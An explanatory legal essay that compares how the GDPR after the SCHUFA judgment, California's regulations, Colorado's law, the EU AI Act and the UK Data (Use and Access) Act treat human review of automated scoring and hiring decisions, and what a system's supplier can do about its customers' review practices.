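The objectors are right that agreement alone proves little. Suppose a manager and a tool each make the right yes-or-no choice 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on

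0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases even if she never sees the output. But the draft applied only when she had seen it, and experiments have found that people often defer to outputs they see. The employer also has the records, while a rejected candidate has no way to find out what went on in the manager's mind. It therefore seems reasonable to make the employer produce the evidence. The best evidence would be a record of the manager's choice from before she saw the tool's ranking, which an employer can collect only if the designer has built the tool to hide the ranking until then.

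Colorado can't yet enforce any of this because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the law in federal court. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law's duties of disclosure and review. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the law, and that the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Legal 500 notes that the court's order doesn't invalidate the law, but that the order's bar on enforcement covers violations that occur during this period. An employer that ignores the law in January might therefore never face a penalty, though that depends on how the case ends.

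### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 puts duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the provider must intend the system for at least one of four purposes:

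- carrying out a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses

The last of these could exempt a system that informs a decision without making it, but the same article removes the exemption for any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their finances, behaviour or performance at work. SCHUFA's score is profiling, so it couldn't qualify as preparatory even if every bank studied it carefully. A program that sorts a loan application's attachments into payslips and tenancy agreements probably could qualify.

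Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A provider can therefore meet its obligations by building good controls and instructions, while an employer that gives its reviewers 30 seconds per applicant may breach its own obligations. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

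The EU has postponed these rules, which now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. A program that checks theft claims for fraud isn't on the list. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the credit scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with new provisions, which have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached through profiling.

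The Act doesn't define "meaningful" with a list like California's, though ministers can make regulations that specify what counts. Until they do, an insurer has to judge for itself whether the handler with 200 flags is meaningfully involved. The score she sees comes from profiling the customer, which is a reason to look closely at what she adds. Her involvement seems meaningful if she opens the file, weighs the garage bill and sometimes pays a flagged claim, but it probably isn't if she only confirms the flag.

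Whom the law treats as the decision-maker matters less in the UK than in the EU. A British company can generally make significant decisions automatically without one of the GDPR's three justifications, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell people about the decision and let them put their own case, have a person intervene and contest the result.

The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they can take it into account. A British credit agency could therefore still argue, as SCHUFA did, that only the lender decides.

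### What a designer can do without seeing the decision

A supplier may know nothing about what happens to a score after delivering it, and how much that matters depends on what each law looks at:

| Law | What matters most | Can human review take a system outside the rule? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | How strongly the lender relies on the score | Only if the score no longer largely determines the result | Already in force |
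| California regulations | The reviewer's understanding, analysis and authority | Yes | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Whether the output affects the outcome | No | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The provider's intended purpose | Not for systems that profile people | 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Yes | February 2026 |

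Rules about intention are the easiest for a supplier to plan for, because it chooses the intended use. But under the EU AI Act, sales material counts as evidence of that choice along with the instructions, and in Colorado a developer's liability for discrimination can depend on how it marketed or configured the system. A company that advises against automatic decisions but publicises them, as Jigsaw did, would weaken its case. A supplier has some protection when customers ignore its instructions. Under Colorado's law, a developer isn't liable for discrimination that results from a use it never intended, marketed or contracted for. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

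The Colorado General Assembly excluded companies whose component ends up in a covered system without their "actual knowledge", which gives them a reason not to ask. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a supplier gains nothing by not asking, because lenders' use of its score can make the score a decision, whether or not the supplier knows about that use. The supplier could require each lender to report how many applicants with low scores received a loan and what else staff considered. Lenders may be reluctant to share this, and a small supplier may not be able to insist.

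The customer also decides who reviews the outputs, how long they have and whether they can overrule the program. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that under the October draft, the company that makes the decision keeps its duties even if another company runs the technology. The supplier can still design the screen so that proper review is possible, and record whether a reviewer opened the file and how long it stayed open. These records would show if a reviewer cleared 200 flags without opening any files, though they wouldn't prove that a reviewer read a file that was open.

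If a European lender won't say how it uses a credit score, the score's supplier would be wise to act as if the score were the decision. The supplier would then need a legal basis for producing the score, a record of the facts behind it, and staff who can explain it to an applicant and reconsider it. Some of the money spent on these measures will go toward scores that lenders barely use.
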